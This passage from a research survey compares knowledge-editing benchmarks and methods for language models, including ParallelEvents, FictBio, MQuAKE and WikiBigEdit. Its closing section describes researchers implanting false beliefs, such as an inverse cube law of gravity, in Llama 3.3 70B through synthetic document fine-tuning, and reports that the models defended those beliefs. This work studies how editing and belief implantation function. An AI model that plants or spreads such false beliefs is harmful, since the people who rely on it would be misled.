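A government reform can supply thousands of related answers at once. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) uses the reform that took effect in Vietnam on 1 July 2025. It reduced the number of provinces from 63 to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 local units, here called wards, with 3,321. An address in Bến Nghé ward, in District 1 of Ho Chi Minh City, is now in Sài Gòn ward, with no district. The law determines the answer to each question about these changes, and the few places that the reform left unchanged serve as controls.

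Phan and Nguyen avoid most of Wikidata's problems by using the official table of old and new wards. They compared it with an independently compiled list, which agreed on 10,564 of the table's 10,565 pairs, and settled disagreements by consulting the legal texts. However, their data comes from one event in one country, so the questions are much less varied than WikiFactDiff's.

They tested 67 existing models, without editing them, to see whether they had learned about the reform from their training, and 20 had. Four of these could name the new province for 68 to 84 percent of the wards whose province had changed its name, but when the ward itself had changed, they could name the new one at most 4 percent of the time. These four models had learned the main news and few of its consequences. Editing could leave a model in the same state, and a tester would need ready-made answers like the ones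 used here to notice.

The results also show that the date of a real update is useful in testing. Of the 20 models that knew about the reform, 14 named the new province alone in at most 11 percent of their answers to undated questions about old addresses. When the question included a date after the reform, the figure rose to as much as 100 percent. The old and new provinces are each correct for some period, so a tester can ask about either period and check whether the model keeps them apart. The Louvre's move to Rome has no date, so a tester would have to invent one to ask where the museum was before the move.

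## The case for testing on fictional but plausible events

Real updates such as the Sunak edit stop being useful as tests once they enter a model's training data, and invented ones such as the Louvre edit contradict much of what the model has learned. Zheng and colleagues try to avoid both problems by inventing future events. The result of the 2034 football World Cup can't be in the training data yet, and any plausible winner the tester picks should contradict little of what the model has learned.

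Testing on events is also closer to how knowledge changes in practice. *Event-level Knowledge Editing* (2024) argues that real updates come from new events, each of which changes several triples at once. An election, for example, can change the head of government, the governing party and what people expect to happen to taxes. The paper's benchmark has 1,515 events and 6,449 questions. An editor is also supposed to update the model's predictions about future trends.

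### How ParallelEvents invents the 2030s

Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, ParallelEvents, contains 41 event graphs, which are networks of triples about invented events between 2030 and 2035. Of these, 26 cover natural disasters. The rest include the 2034 World Cup, two American sports seasons, four places that become cities, an economic crisis, a film and a British general election with two alternative results. The graphs vary greatly in size. The World Cup graph has 47,748 new facts, including the names of players' spouses.

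To create an event, the researchers took Wikidata's entries for real events of the same type and asked a language model to write a new entry in the same format. For a linked event, they gave the model the first event and asked for another that resulted from it. Typhoon Kael, one of the invented disasters, has three kinds of triple:

(Typhoon Kael, wind speed, 130 knots), which gives an attribute

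(Typhoon Kael, location, Japan), which links two entities

(Typhoon Kael, has effect, 2032 Okinawa Floods), which links a cause to its effect

The fictional events match what people already know about the future, such as the venue of a scheduled tournament. Half of the World Cup players are real current players, and the rest are invented. All the party leaders in the British election are invented.

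The language model's drafts needed a lot of correction. Two annotators, one of them an author of the paper, checked that the facts within each event were consistent, such as a typhoon's severity matching its wind speed or a tournament bracket being possible. They also checked for consistency across events, so that no two typhoons hit the same place at the same time. They discarded and regenerated more than a quarter of the events, and in the events they kept, they corrected about 35 percent of the entities by hand. Typical errors were a coach who appeared twice, events in the wrong order and impossible brackets. The model could not produce consistent vote counts, so people worked these out using random numbers. Building the benchmark took about 350 hours, and it covers only six topics.

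The benchmark has three types of question. The table below illustrates each type with questions about Typhoon Kael and gives the number of each in the main experiment.

| Type | Example | Expected answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | What was Typhoon Kael's wind speed? | 130 knots | 536 |
| Multi-hop | What was the wind speed of the typhoon that caused the 2032 Okinawa floods? | 130 knots | 389 |
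| Causal | What happened to insurance premiums in Okinawa after the 2032 floods? | They rose because of the flood damage | 389 |

The multi-hop questions require about three hops on average. The answers to the causal questions are not in the graph, so the model being tested has to work out what the fictional event would lead to. An answer counts as correct if it names a relevant cause and gets the resulting trend right. Two language models grade the answers, and people settle the roughly 6 percent on which the models disagree.

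Because the testers decide everything that happens in this future, they can also write questions that have no answer. Zheng and colleagues wrote 258 of these. Some are about events that nobody inserted, and others are about details that the inserted facts don't include, such as the exact temperature during a hurricane. The edited model should decline to answer them. Such questions are harder to write about real events, because the model's training data may contain an answer that the tester hasn't seen.

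### Results after inserting 542 facts

The main experiment inserts 542 facts from 29 events, nearly all disasters and the rest sports. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on LLaMA 3.1 8B. WISE writes edits into a separate copy of some of the model's weights. IKE is an in-context method that here puts 32 retrieved facts in the prompt. Synapse is Zheng and colleagues' own training method.

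| Method | All questions | Single-hop | Multi-hop | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| WISE | 6.9 | 7.5 | 2.3 | 12.6 |
| ROME | 7.6 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 13.4 |
| MEMIT | 9.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 | 12.9 |
| IKE | 64.2 | 95.5 | 44.0 | 41.4 |
| Synapse | 73.7 | 87.5 | 44.2 | 84.3 |
| Synapse with ten retrieved facts | 79.8 | 98.5 | 54.8 | 76.9 |

(AlphaEdit's total is higher than all three of its parts, so at least one of its figures must be wrong. For Synapse, the paper gives totals of both 73.67 and 74.11 percent.)

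The four weight editors averaged 6.31 percent on LLaMA 3.1 8B, the only model on which Zheng and colleagues tested them. Methods that look up facts by following a chain of links, such as MeLLo, averaged 17.09 percent on the same model and declined to answer 72.53 percent of the time. Two in-context methods, including IKE, averaged 63.32 percent on LLaMA, 57.73 percent on OLMo 3 7B and 53.73 percent on Gemma 3 4B. Synapse scored 73.67, 64.92 and 79.07 percent on the same three models.

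Synapse trains the model in two stages. In the first, the model trains on news articles that GPT-4.1 writes about each event, with 210 articles for the 542 facts. In the second, GPT-4.1 writes questions, each with a good and a bad response, and the model learns to prefer the good one. The bad response may be outdated, made up or an unnecessary refusal. When a question has no answer, refusing is the good response. The researchers mix in an equal amount of general training data to protect the model's other abilities.

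Synapse's lead over IKE on LLaMA comes entirely from the causal questions. IKE was better at direct recall, and the two were almost level on multi-hop questions. Without the causal questions, IKE would lead with about 74 percent to Synapse's 69. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether the causal questions are a good measure of updating.

### Why weight editors fail on new subjects

Zheng and colleagues think the weight editors failed mainly because so many of the entities were new. These editors modify associations the model already has. ROME's key for the Louvre represents a subject the model has plenty of information about. "Typhoon Kael" is a common word followed by an unfamiliar name, so its key may mostly reflect typhoons in general, and the model has no stored information about this particular typhoon for the editor to redirect.

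New subjects probably cause another problem because the model needs many facts about them at once. The facts about Kael's wind speed, location and effects will have very similar keys because they share a subject, but each fact needs a different value. MEMIT's single weight change will be a compromise between these values and may give none of the right answers.

These explanations may not account for the whole failure. The edited models often wrote incoherent text, which suggests more general damage. Inserting fewer facts didn't help, since ROME and MEMIT averaged only 7.94 percent with 150 facts. AlphaEdit scored just 1.5 percent, but it did much better on real facts in Yang and colleagues' experiment, which made more edits to a similar model. Some of that difference could come from the set-up, since Zheng and colleagues took the editors' settings from earlier work.

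### FictBio and the fictional prime minister

Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, base their test set, FictBio, on the real updates in MQuAKE-T. They keep the real subject of each update and replace only the new officeholder with a fictional person. In FictBio, South Korea's new head of state is Min-jun Choi instead of Yoon Suk-yeol, and the new British prime minister is Eleanor Sterling.

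The language model Gemini 3 wrote a short biography of each person and a news story about the appointment. Sterling was born in York in 1978, studied history at Durham and worked for BP before entering government. The institutions and places are real, which gives the model being edited something to connect her to. FictBio also includes some fictional moves of company headquarters to real cities, such as Google's to New York.

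The fictional names control for what the model learned about the new person before the edit. A model may name Sunak after an edit partly because its training data described him as chancellor, or even as prime minister. It can't have learned that Eleanor Sterling leads the country unless FictBio was in its training data. But the edit still has to replace an old answer, and this type of change happens all the time.

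Gao and colleagues also control for gaps in the model's older knowledge. They kept a case only if both models, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, could answer the full multi-hop question with the old officeholder and recall each of the unchanged facts in it. One question is about the head of state of Toomas Hendrik Ilves's country. The model must already recall that he is Estonian, so if it fails to name Marek Lepp, Estonia's fictional president, the problem is with its handling of the new fact. This left 382 cases, based on just 38 new facts.

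Another 32 questions need two or three new facts. One asks who leads the local government of the city where the company that developed Android has its headquarters. The model has to combine Google's move to New York with the appointment of a fictional mayor, Cassandra Vane.

FictBio's results help explain why the weight editors did so badly on ParallelEvents. When Qwen3 answered without writing out its reasoning first, ROME's edits succeeded on 90.3 percent of the original questions, MEMIT's on 91.2 percent and AlphaEdit's on 96.5 percent. Unfamiliar objects are therefore not a major obstacle for these editors. This fits the idea that unfamiliar subjects caused the poor results on ParallelEvents, although FictBio's 38 edits to a much larger model are also an easier task than ParallelEvents' 542.

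Even on MQuAKE-T, the editing methods succeeded on only 3 to 4 percent of multi-hop questions. Gao and colleagues' method, which trains the model on multi-hop questions about the new facts, reached 93.8 percent.

### Predictable events and missing old beliefs

Simulated events may be more predictable than real ones, which is one objection to using them. A language model that invents a typhoon based on past ones in Wikidata will probably produce a typical typhoon. A model asked for a plausible change of British prime minister is unlikely to suggest a term as short as Liz Truss's. Human annotators also removed whatever seemed unrealistic, which favors predictable events further.

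Predictability matters most for the causal questions, because someone who has never heard of the Okinawa floods could still guess that insurance premiums rose. After ROME's edits, the model answered 6.7 percent of the single-hop questions correctly but 13.4 percent of the causal ones, and the pattern was similar for WISE. The model is unlikely to have learned an event's consequences better than its basic facts, so it may have guessed some of the causal answers. Zheng and colleagues could make the test harder by adding events with surprising outcomes, such as a flood after which premiums fell because the government took over the insurance.

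Real news is also messier, since early reports of a disaster disagree about the number of deaths and later ones correct them. The facts in ParallelEvents are consistent by design, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that updating a model from noisy or contradictory sources would probably need an extra step to resolve the conflicts.

Another objection is that a model has no old belief about a new entity. Before the edit, it has no answer for Typhoon Kael's wind speed, so the test can't show whether an editor removes outdated information. This is a serious limitation if the purpose is to update an existing fact, such as replacing Johnson with Sunak. ParallelEvents does include some changes to existing entities, most clearly the British election, but the election is not among the 29 events in the main experiment. It appears only in a larger experiment with 1,536 facts, where IKE answered 57.7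 percent of the election questions correctly and Synapse answered 73.9 percent. IKE scored 62.9 percent on disasters, so the election wasn't much harder for it.

FictBio largely avoids this objection, because each new officeholder replaces a real one. But its fictions go out of date sooner. In one of its news stories, Sofia Carrasco becomes president of Chile on 11 March 2026, the day José Antonio Kast actually took office. For a model trained on text about his presidency, the Carrasco edit is now an ordinary counterfactual.

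The events in ParallelEvents will eventually have the same problem, but Zheng and colleagues can postpone it by using a program to create new events. For example, the program can move a hurricane from August 2030 to September 2043, and it can shuffle locations, winners and costs within realistic limits. Shuffling also helps if the published benchmark ends up in training data. Changing only the dates would help less, because a model that had memorised the old version could still answer most of the questions.

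### Testing a method on its authors' own benchmark

Zheng and colleagues designed both the benchmark and the method that does best on it. GPT-4.1 wrote Synapse's training articles and questions from the same facts the test covers, so the training might simply prepare the model for this style of question.

They reply that other models trained on the same synthetic articles and questions with ordinary fine-tuning did no better than IKE. They conclude that Synapse's advantage comes from the method and not from a resemblance between the training data and the test. They also gave the synthetic material to IKE's retriever, and IKE's score on LLaMA fell from 64.2 to 53.6 percent. Only 1.79 percent of the training questions overlapped with test questions. Synapse still scored 70.5 percent when a weaker open model replaced GPT-4.1 as the writer.

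This is good evidence that access to the data isn't enough to do well. It doesn't show that the benchmark is neutral, because a method can also benefit from what its authors chose to measure. Synapse trains directly on causal questions and penalises unnecessary refusals. The in-context methods refused to answer 44 percent of the causal questions, perhaps partly because models tend to avoid explaining events that supposedly happened in 2032. Some of Synapse's lead may therefore come from refusing less often, which is useful in practice but doesn't mean the model learned more about the event.

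The methods weren't tuned equally either. Zheng and colleagues chose the best stage of Synapse's training using a separate set of ParallelEvents questions, but ran the weight editors with settings from earlier work. Unequal tuning can hardly explain a gap of more than 60 percentage points, but it could matter for the smaller gap between Synapse and IKE.

A benchmark made by other researchers is a better check. Zheng and colleagues tested Synapse on MQuAKE-Remastered, a corrected version of MQuAKE, using 100 counterfactual edits. On new questions whose answers should change, Synapse scored 77 percent, compared with 33 percent for GWalk, a method that retrieves facts from a graph. On questions whose answers should stay the same, GWalk scored 67 percent and Synapse 52 percent. Gao and colleagues also tested a method of their own on FictBio, but most of their multi-hop questions come from MQuAKE-T,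 which other researchers wrote three years earlier.

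## Do invented and real edits rank the editors alike?

A test made of invented edits can give every editor too high a score and still be useful, as long as it ranks them correctly. Someone who wants to keep a model up to date mainly needs to know which editor to use. If the same editor does best on invented edits like the Louvre's and real ones like Sunak's, the invented test is good enough for choosing an editor.

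Several research groups have tested the same editors on both invented and real edits. The two rankings mostly agree on the best and worst editors but often differ on the ones in between. These differences are hard to attribute to the facts being false, because the relations, the wording of the questions and sometimes the number of edits changed too.

### Five editors on WikiFactDiff

In 2024, Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested five editors on 10,412 real replacements from WikiFactDiff, using GPT-J. They also tested a simple form of in-context editing. Meng and colleagues had already tested four of the five on CounterFact with the same model, so the two sets of results can be compared. The table gives the percentage of prompts that pass the comparison of probabilities and, for reworded prompts, the average gap in percentage points.

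| Editor | Efficacy, invented | Efficacy, real | Generalization, invented | Generalization, real | Gap, invented | Gap, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 44.6 | 18.6 | 44.4 | −7.4 | −1.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 99.6 | 96.6 | 99.5 | 71.0 | 45.7 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.6 | 72.9 | 47.9 | 53.6 | 30.4 | 1.1 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 99.4 | 53.6 | 96.5 | 11.0 | 28.8 |
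| ROME | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 98.0 | 74.1 | 59.5 |
| MEMIT | – | 99.5 | – | 94.4 | – | 42.1 |
| In-context | – | 98.9 | – | 93.3 | – | 30.8 |

Ammar Khodja and colleagues say that their results "mainly agree" with those on CounterFact, and conclude that editors do equally well whether or not an edit is realistic. The broad pattern is the same on both datasets, with ROME the best editor overall, plain fine-tuning damaging other facts, and limited fine-tuning generalizing poorly.

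The two rankings differ more in the details. MEND's generalization was far behind ROME's on CounterFact, at 53.6 percent to 99.1, but almost level with it on the real facts in WikiFactDiff. This is partly because the pass rate separates editors poorly on real facts, where the unedited GPT-J starts at 44.6 percent and five of the six methods reached an efficacy of nearly 99 percent or more. The average gap separates them better. By that measure ROME still clearly led MEND, though its lead shrank from 63 points on CounterFact to 31 on WikiFactDiff. MEND also trailed limited fine-tuning by 19 points on CounterFact but led it by 28 on WikiFactDiff.

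The rewordings could explain much of MEND's improvement. CounterFact puts irrelevant text before its reworded prompts, whereas WikiFactDiff uses clean sentences such as "Lionel Messi's head coach is". ROME computes its edit over several short openings, which probably prepares it for irrelevant text. MEND has no such step, so the irrelevant text may have lowered its CounterFact scores for reasons that have little to do with the facts being false.

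Limited fine-tuning did worse on real facts than on invented ones, even when tested with the wording used in the edit. Its efficacy fell from 99.6 to 72.9 percent. Rounding might explain the drop. Ammar Khodja and colleagues ran GPT-J in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so rounding could erase many of the tiny weight changes that this method allows.

Ranked by damage to neighbouring facts, the editors come in the same order on both sets, except that ROME and limited fine-tuning are nearly tied for least damage. On CounterFact, the old object remained more probable than the new one for 79 percent of neighbours after both ROME and limited fine-tuning, 54 percent after MEND, and 10 percent after plain fine-tuning. On WikiFactDiff, the probability of the neighbours' correct answers fell by 0.6 percentage points after ROME, 0.3 after limited fine-tuning,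 1.0 after MEND, and 5.6 after plain fine-tuning. MEND may look better on WikiFactDiff partly because the neighbours there don't have to share the old object, so they are less likely to reveal that an editor replaces "Paris" everywhere.

### ROME and MEND change places on MQuAKE

The clearest reversal comes from Zhong and colleagues, who in 2023 tested four editors on GPT-J with both the invented edits of MQuAKE-CF and the real updates of MQuAKE-T. The table shows multi-hop accuracy when the model answers directly and when the prompt leads it to write out its reasoning step by step. The figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which they removed some invented edits that contradicted each other.

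| Editor | Invented, direct | Real, direct | Invented, step by step | Real, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original answers) | 40.5 | 34.3 | 39.5 | 46.8 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MEND | 8.0 | 16.0 | 11.7 | 38.2 |
| ROME | 7.4 | 0.3 | 19.9 | 11.3 |
| MEMIT | 7.0 | 0.3 | 11.8 | 4.8 |

With step-by-step reasoning, ROME scored 8 points higher than MEND on invented edits but 27 points lower on real ones. Someone who chose ROME based on the invented edits would have gotten less than a third of MEND's accuracy on the real ones.

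The reversal depends on the prompt, however. When the model answered directly, MEND led on both sets, slightly on invented edits and by a wide margin on real ones. On the simpler task of recalling the edited fact, ROME led on both sets, by 88.3 percent to 73.2 on invented edits and 100 to 99 on real ones. MeLLo, which looks up stored edits, did better than both overall, scoring 38.9 percent on invented edits and 85.9 on real ones with the same model.

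The two parts of MQuAKE differ in several ways besides whether the edits are true. Each question in the real set involves one edit, while a question in the invented set can involve up to four. About three quarters of the questions in the real set have two hops, compared with 38 percent of those the researchers used from the invented set. GPT-J's accuracy before editing also differed between the sets, and Zhong and colleagues accepted outdated answers when scoring the unedited model on the real set.

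The number of edits and the number of hops don't explain the reversal. ROME still led MEND on invented questions with one edit, by 23.7 percent to 12.7, and on those with two hops, by 37.3 to 11.3.

The fairest comparison would use the 599 invented questions with two hops and one edit. The published percentages are enough to show that ROME beat MEND on these too. ROME answered about 423 two-hop questions correctly, some with one edit and the rest with two. It correctly answered only about 277 two-edit questions of any length, so at least 146 of its correct two-hop answers must have involved a single edit. MEND answered only about 128 two-hop questions correctly in total, so it must have got fewer of the 599 right.

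Starting accuracy doesn't explain the reversal either. ROME kept 50 percent of the unedited model's score on invented edits, and MEND kept 30 percent. On real edits, ROME kept 24 percent and MEND kept 82 percent.

The most likely remaining explanation is the difference in relations. The real edits cover only six, all about officeholders, while the invented edits cover 37. If MEND is particularly good at such relations, as Zhong and colleagues suspect, it should also beat ROME on invented changes of head of state, and the reversal would have nothing to do with whether the edits are true.

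The real set's 1,868 questions may also provide less evidence than 1,868 independent questions would, because many can share one edit. In FictBio, which is based on MQuAKE-T, 382 questions share 38 new facts. If MEND happened to do well on a few countries, that could change its score a lot.

### Popular subjects in RippleEdits

RippleEdits, which Cohen and colleagues built in 2023, has one real subset and two invented ones, so we can see how much two invented sets can differ. The real edits come from Wikidata triples that changed during a 250-day period after July 2022. For the invented edits, the researchers replaced an object with another from the same relation, so the capital of France might become London. One invented subset uses subjects from across Wikidata, and the other uses subjects with very popular Wikipedia pages.

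Six kinds of question test the model on the consequences of an edit. One kind, logical generalization, covers facts that follow from the edit by a rule. For example, if an edit gives Prince a new sibling, Prince also becomes that person's sibling. The table includes results for GPT-3, a model from before ChatGPT, with the new fact in the prompt.

| | Real | Invented, random subjects | Invented, popular subjects |
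|---|---|---|---|
| Edits in the subset | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average daily views of the subject's page | 190 | 68 | 7,377 |
| Average daily views of the object's page | 2,852 | 1,380 | 1,177 |
| GPT-3, average over all kinds of question (percent) | 82.8 | 90.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-3, logical generalization (percent) | 33.3 | 69.0 | 31.0 |

The average for real edits falls between the averages for the two invented subsets. On logical generalization, real edits score nearly the same as invented edits to popular subjects, and both score far below invented edits to random subjects. The difference between the two invented subsets is even larger for ROME, whose logical generalization on GPT-J was 53.8 percent for random subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues think that popular subjects are harder because more facts depend on them. Anyone who compares real and invented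 edits without controlling for popularity could easily mistake its effect for the effect of whether the edits are true.

In-context editing beat ROME when averaged over the three subsets, by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, and by 29 points on LLaMA 7B. It later beat ROME by a wide margin on the simulated events in ParallelEvents too. But the order can differ for individual kinds of question. One kind combines the edit with a fact about the new object, for example by asking for the profession of Prince's new sibling. On these questions, with GPT-NeoX, ROME led by 54.3 percent to 29.0 for real edits, but in-context editing led by 92.4 to 29.4 for invented edits to popular subjects. With LLaMA, in-context editing led for real edits too, by 74.8 to 47.8.

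Such a reversal is weak evidence because Cohen and colleagues score each method on a different selection of cases. They keep an edit only if the method succeeded in making the model state the new fact. This lets them study consequences separately from recall, but failed edits don't lower a method's score. Suppose one editor succeeds on 90 of 100 edits and gets the related questions right for half of those, while another succeeds on 40 and gets them right for 60 percent. The second editor ranks higher, although it gets the consequences right for only 24 edits and the first does so for 45.

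The researchers also keep a related question only if the model could answer its parts before the edit. For instance, before asking about Prince's new siblings, they check that the model can name the relevant children. This is sensible, since a model can't combine facts it hasn't learned. But it removes cases where the new object is unfamiliar, which are a large part of what could make real updates difficult.

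These rules affect the subsets unequally. With GPT-J, an average of 801 of the 2,000 real edits (40 percent) remained, compared with 72 percent of the invented edits to random subjects and 76 percent of those to popular subjects. About a third of the related questions remained for the real edits and for random subjects, compared with 76 percent for popular subjects. The published accuracies therefore cover the easier part of the real subset and most of the popular-subject subset.

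### Newer editors on CounterFact, zsRE and WikiBigEdit

Yang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that bears on the stress-test argument. It avoids several of these problems because it used the same scoring and the same number of edits for CounterFact, zsRE and WikiBigEdit. It tested seven editors on three models. The table gives efficacy on Llama 3 8B, with each editor's rank in brackets.

| Editor | CounterFact (invented) | zsRE (invented) | WikiBigEdit (real) |
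|---|---|---|---|
| LocFT-BF | 99.7 (1) | 99.0 (1) | 98.9 (1) |
| AlphaEdit | 94.3 (2) | 64.5 (3) | 64.7 (4) |
| MEMIT | 71.9 (3) | 26.2 (5) | 10.8 (6) |
| UltraEdit | 68.3 (4) | 34.9 (4) | 72.7 (2) |
| RLEdit | 65.3 (5) | 66.7 (2) | 71.1 (3) |
| WISE | 19.8 (6) | 4.2 (6) | 30.3 (5) |
| RECT | 0.5 (7) | 0.0 (7) | 0.0 (7) |

LocFT-BF is the researchers' own form of fine-tuning. RLEdit uses reinforcement learning to train a network that produces weight changes, while UltraEdit calculates each change in one step without training. RECT is a locate-and-edit method that limits how much each edit can change the weights.

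LocFT-BF ranked first on all three sets with all three models, so the best editor was the same for invented and real edits. The order below it changed a lot. MEMIT ranked second or third on CounterFact, depending on the model, but fifth or sixth on WikiBigEdit. UltraEdit ranked higher on WikiBigEdit than on CounterFact with two of the three models.

A rank correlation puts a number on this. If d is the difference between an editor's ranks on two sets and n is the number of editors, Spearman's rank correlation is

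ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

It is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The efficacy scores that Yang and colleagues report give these values:

| Model | CounterFact and WikiBigEdit | zsRE and WikiBigEdit | CounterFact and zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

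The correlations are fairly high, but much of that comes from LocFT-BF at the top and RECT near the bottom. Without those two, the correlation between CounterFact and WikiBigEdit drops to −0.1 on Llama, 0.2 on Mistral and 0.1 on Qwen, so CounterFact results gave almost no indication of how the other five editors would rank on real facts. The correlations between zsRE and WikiBigEdit are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8. Five editors are too few for precise estimates, but zsRE correlated more strongly with WikiBigEdit than CounterFact did on every model.

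Choosing an editor by its score on CounterFact or zsRE can lead to a much lower score on WikiBigEdit. Among the six older editors, picking the best one on CounterFact would give a WikiBigEdit score 8 points below that of the best available editor with Llama, 27 points below with Mistral and 43 points below with Qwen. Picking by zsRE would give a score 2 points below with Llama, 27 with Mistral and 8 with Qwen.

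Because zsRE's edits are invented too, the form of the prompts may matter more here than whether the edits are false. zsRE and WikiBigEdit both use questions, whereas CounterFact uses sentences to complete. Generalization scores also support this. After MEMIT's edits, Llama gave the new answer to 48.5 percent of CounterFact's reworded prompts, the highest figure for any editor, but to only 10.8 percent of WikiBigEdit's, the second lowest. MEMIT, like ROME, prepares its edits for prompts preceded by irrelevant text, which doesn't help with WikiBigEdit's rewordings.

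Specificity is even harder to compare across these sets. *HoReN* (2026) explains that WikiBigEdit takes its control questions from facts with the same subject as the edit and a related relation, which makes them much harder than zsRE's. An editor may rank lower for specificity on WikiBigEdit than on zsRE simply because the control questions are harder.

*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports another reversal, between ENCORE and LyapLock, two editors designed for long sequences of edits. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, ENCORE's efficacy on CounterFact was 92.0 percent and LyapLock's was 37.4. ENCORE also led on zsRE, 90.9 percent to 77.1. But on WikiBigEdit, ENCORE scored 4.8 percent and LyapLock scored 62.6.

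The WikiBigEdit run was more than three times as long, with 32,541 edits, and ENCORE failed only after about 25,000. It also applied one edit at a time, while the shorter runs used each editor's own settings, which could involve batches. So the reversal probably reflects how many edits each editor can take before it fails. A fix from Liu and colleagues supports this explanation. They argue that each edit makes the weights larger, which makes the next edit's value vector larger, and so on. Their method, NAS, breaks this cycle by rescaling every value vector to a fixed length measured on the unedited model. With NAS added, ENCORE scored 76.8 percent on WikiBigEdit and LyapLock 75.7, putting ENCORE narrowly ahead again.

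The same paper includes a case where the editors rank in the same order on both sets. On WikiRecent, a set of 1,266 recent facts, AlphaEdit with NAS scored 96.7 percent, AlphaEdit alone scored 95.1, and MEMIT, RECT and a similar method called PRUNE all scored zero. On 19,086 zsRE edits, AlphaEdit with NAS scored 93.2 percent, AlphaEdit alone scored 22.3, and the other three scored below 1. The gap between the top two was 1.6 points on WikiRecent but 70.9 on zsRE, probably again because of the number of edits.

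### An experiment that varies only the truth

To find out whether falsehood itself changes the ranking, a tester would have to hold everything else constant. Comparing an existing "factual" set with an existing "counterfactual" one isn't enough. In *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested their editor on both kinds of knowledge, using zsRE and a version of CounterFact. It came first on both, which is encouraging for their editor, but the two sets also differ in subjects, relations and wording.

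A matched experiment would make two versions of each edit, one real and one invented. For example, if a model's training text ends in the spring of 2022, when Boris Johnson was prime minister, one copy of the model would get the real update to Rishi Sunak. Another would get an invented update to Jeremy Hunt, also a well-known Conservative who had stood for the party leadership. The subject, relation, old answer, rewordings and control questions would be the same for both copies.

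The two names should also have about the same probability before the edit, the same number of tokens and similarly popular Wikipedia pages, since these could affect editing. The model should be able to answer the same questions about both men, such as whom they married, so that multi-hop questions are equally difficult. For numbers, the tester could choose a false value that differs from the old one by as much as the real value does, but in the opposite direction. One of WikiFactDiff's real updates changes Japan's population from 125.96 million to 125.44 million, so the false version would be 126.48 million.

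If the real and invented edits are well matched, we have strong reason to expect the same results from both. The training text ends before the change of prime minister, so the model can't have learned from it which man got the job. Truth could matter only through things that tend to accompany it, such as earlier articles that hinted at the outcome, and the matching is meant to remove those. Any remaining difference would show that the matching had missed something important.

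The result to look at is not whether real edits score higher on average but whether the gap between two editors changes. For editors A and B, this is

I = (A_real − B_real) − (A_invented − B_invented)

If *I* is close to zero, the gap between the editors on invented edits predicts their gap on real ones. For ROME and MEND on MQuAKE with step-by-step reasoning, *I* is (11.3 − 38.2) − (19.9 − 11.7), or about −35 points. A fairly small matched experiment could detect an effect of that size. With 1,000 pairs of edits, accuracies around 50 percent and independent outcomes, the margin of error would be about 6 points.

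WikiFactDiff could supply the real edits for such an experiment, since its 10,412 replacements cover 157 relations and already have rewordings and neighbours. The tester would mainly need to find a false object to pair with each new one. A third version would also be useful, with objects drawn at random from the same relation, as in CounterFact. One of these random edits might make Justin Trudeau the British prime minister. If the editors' ranking changed only for this version, the cause would be the strangeness of the random edits, and testers could fix it by choosing more plausible false facts.

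A tester could run an easier check with MQuAKE alone. Its invented edits cover 37 relations, including several kinds of officeholder, so the tester could compare ROME and MEND on just the officeholder edits. If MEND won there too, its success on the real updates would be due to the type of fact. If ROME still won, the case for testing real updates separately would be considerably stronger.

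## Do false facts cause failures that true ones would not?

Without a matched experiment, the best evidence on whether falsehood itself matters comes from studies that vary how plausible an edit is. An implausible edit could lower an editor's score in two ways. The model may return to its old answer because the new one conflicts with so much of what it has learned. Or it may learn the new fact but still lose marks on questions about its consequences, because nobody knows what else would be true if the United Kingdom were in Oceania. A better editor might fix the first problem, but it can't fix the second because those questions have no right answer.

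### Implanting 24 claims in Llama 3.3 70B

Slocum and colleagues deliberately varied the plausibility of false claims. They implanted 24 in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and sorted them into four groups by how much prior knowledge each one contradicts.

| Group | Claims | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |
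| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that takes some checking |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |

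(The last group is less tidy than the others. The published list includes the June 2025 attacks on state lawmakers in Minnesota, which really happened, perhaps because it gives the real event instead of the altered version.)

The researchers compared synthetic document fine-tuning with prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions, and they kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they split their description of the altered world into single-sentence claims and rewrote each one as an edit, such as changing the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F.

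To test generality, the researchers set tasks that depend on the implanted claim without mentioning it. A model given the cake claim might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Claude judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true fact, and they left out ambiguous responses. Prompted and document-trained models used the implanted claims in most practical tasks, except when the claims were egregious. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly didn't use them.

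To test robustness, the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. In other tests, they asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, or had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim. Document-trained models usually kept to the claims in the three milder groups, and some defended them with details from the documents. The egregious claims held up less well. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when criticising a text.

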